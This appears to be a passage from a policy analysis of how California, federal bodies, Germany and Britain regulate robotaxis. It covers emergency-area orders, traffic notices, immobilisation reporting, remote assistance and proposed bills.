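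The two-minute rule requires the company to send the order within two minutes but sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. The DMV adopted this wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the 2024 law. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could reach a fire before the company had to send the order. In gridlock, a car already inside the area may be unable to leave. Depending on the circumstances, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter or stay in the area.

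These orders would probably not have prevented the gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on July 4, three days after the rule took effect. The regulations define an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action. A fireworks show is neither sudden nor unexpected, so the city would have had to wait until the crowds caused an emergency. Companies also have 30 business days to set up the system after an agency asks to use it, so an agency that asked on July 1 might have waited until mid-August.

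### Traffic violations and immobilised cars

Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly paper, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to report its own violation.

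A company must certify that it designed its software to obey the Vehicle Code, except when breaking it is necessary to make the car's occupants or other road users safer. Crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane to save ten minutes behind a delivery truck does not fit that exception, so an officer could issue a notice. The exception might apply if the robotaxi were holding up an ambulance.

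Companies must also report immobilised cars to the DMV every quarter. If this rule took effect when it was adopted, the first reports covered July to September 2026. These reports are part of the data that replaced disengagement reports. The DMV dropped those because it found they gave little insight into safety.

The DMV counts a stop in an active travel lane as an immobilisation only if someone then has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and drives off after receiving a remote agent's advice does not count. Operators had urged a similar narrow definition on the Public Utilities Commission, which rejected it. The DMV's count is useful for measuring the burden on roadside crews, but it will miss nearly all the cases in which slow remote help holds up a street.

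The DMV's most important new power is to restrict a permit without suspending it. In August 2023, when it could only suspend or revoke permits, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or require a person in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo on freeways. It can also suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. After Waymo's November recall for closed lanes, which had no final remedy, the DMV could apparently have used this power to stop every driverless Waymo in the state. A freeway restriction fit the fault better because the recall did not concern city streets.

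### Federal requests, plans and bills

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Markey reported on the seven companies in March 2026. In his letter to NHTSA on March 31, he accepted that remote agents are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He asked the agency to investigate because the companies' practices vary widely and they disclose little. A senator's request does not require NHTSA to open an investigation.

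NHTSA has been more active on emergency scenes. In July, it told developers that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public," as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

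Federal requirements like these could override some of California's. Under federal law, a state can't enforce a different safety standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. A federal rule on how cars react to fire engines might override a state one. State rules on licences for remote agents would probably remain in force, since states have traditionally licensed drivers.

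Representative Kevin Mullin of San Mateo introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on July 28, and San Francisco's leaders supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would create standard procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures, Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, explains. Other proposals deal with remote agents or reporting:

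| Proposal | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mullin's bill | Procedures around emergency crews and closures | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Markey's planned bill | Remote agents' location, latency and qualifications | His office announced it in March 2026 |
| H.R. 4376 | Publication of driverless miles and unplanned stops | Introduced in the House |
| House transport bill | Location of remote agents for driverless trucks | A committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 |

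Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The same blocked lane in Germany and Britain

Germany put the remote role into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Every driverless car needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch the car constantly. Suppose a delivery truck blocks the lane. If the car can pass legally, it may do so alone. If it would have to break a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, the Act lays down these steps:

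1. The car puts itself in a minimal risk condition, which in Germany means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes one or more ways to continue and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre if the data are good enough to assess it and it would not endanger traffic.
4. The car checks the manoeuvre itself, and stays stopped if it would put anyone at risk.

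This lets a human decide whether to set a traffic rule aside, which is the decision software is least suited to make. It also makes clear who made that decision, which California's rules leave open. The drawback is that the car has to stop and wait at every such truck.

Germany requires far more of its supervisors than California does of remote assistants. The 2022 ordinance accompanying the Act required an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. A degree seems unlikely to help someone recognise a parked truck, and the requirement would make it expensive to keep enough people on call for a blackout. The Act also requires a car to enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its connection to the supervisor. This is sensible for one car, but in a city-wide network failure it could stop an entire fleet at once.

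Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is looser. The government has planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. A vehicle that travels with nobody responsible for driving it must have a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the detailed duties to later regulations and prescribes no procedure for a blocked lane. The car would have to pass the truck with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. If it got stuck, the operator would have to notice and deal with it, whether by advising the car or sending a crew.

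Under the British Act, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it to intervene immediately in the driving. This condition would rule out a remote driver watching the road with a hand on the controls, but allow an agent to answer occasional questions.

### Local powers and national rules

San Francisco has to clear up after stranded robotaxis but can't regulate how they drive. Mayor Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, in July to ask for tougher standards, saying that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". KQED notes that Lurie has little authority to set such standards himself. He has promoted the city as the birthplace of driverless cars, which makes his request harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

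Other cities have made a similar case to federal regulators through NACTO, an association of city transport officials. *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (NACTO, 2026) responded to NHTSA's request for comments on the agency's national framework. Cities' strongest argument is that they see failures that crash statistics leave out and pay for the police and fire crews who deal with them.

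Unions also want tighter control. Sam Gebler of the San Francisco firefighters' union told KQED that he doesn't think the technology is ready. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, called the DMV's new rules "reckless" and want the legislature to decide, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. Their complaint is mainly about heavy trucks and drivers' jobs, so it adds little to the case for rules on remote helpers.

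Operators have long preferred a single national framework. Their best reason is that a robotaxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and a company can't sensibly maintain different driving software for each city. They also have a good case against fixed limits on staffing and location. A company that must keep the same number of agents per car can't reduce staff when better software reduces requests for help, and a rule on location would exclude agents in the Philippines and allow agents in Michigan regardless of how careful they are.

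These objections do not apply to a test of results. California could require each company to simulate the failure of a third of the traffic signals in its area and show that its agents would answer nearly every stopped car within 30 seconds. The company could meet the target with more agents, fewer requests or a smaller fleet, and its agents could work anywhere. The state already sets an answering time for the emergency phone line and leaves the staffing to the company.

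Cities have a stronger claim to decide where robotaxis go on a particular day than how they drive. Britain gives local authorities more power than California does, because a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. California could make a smaller change by letting its cities order robotaxis away from planned events as well as emergencies. This would require little extra work from companies, which must already be able to receive such orders and pass them to their cars.
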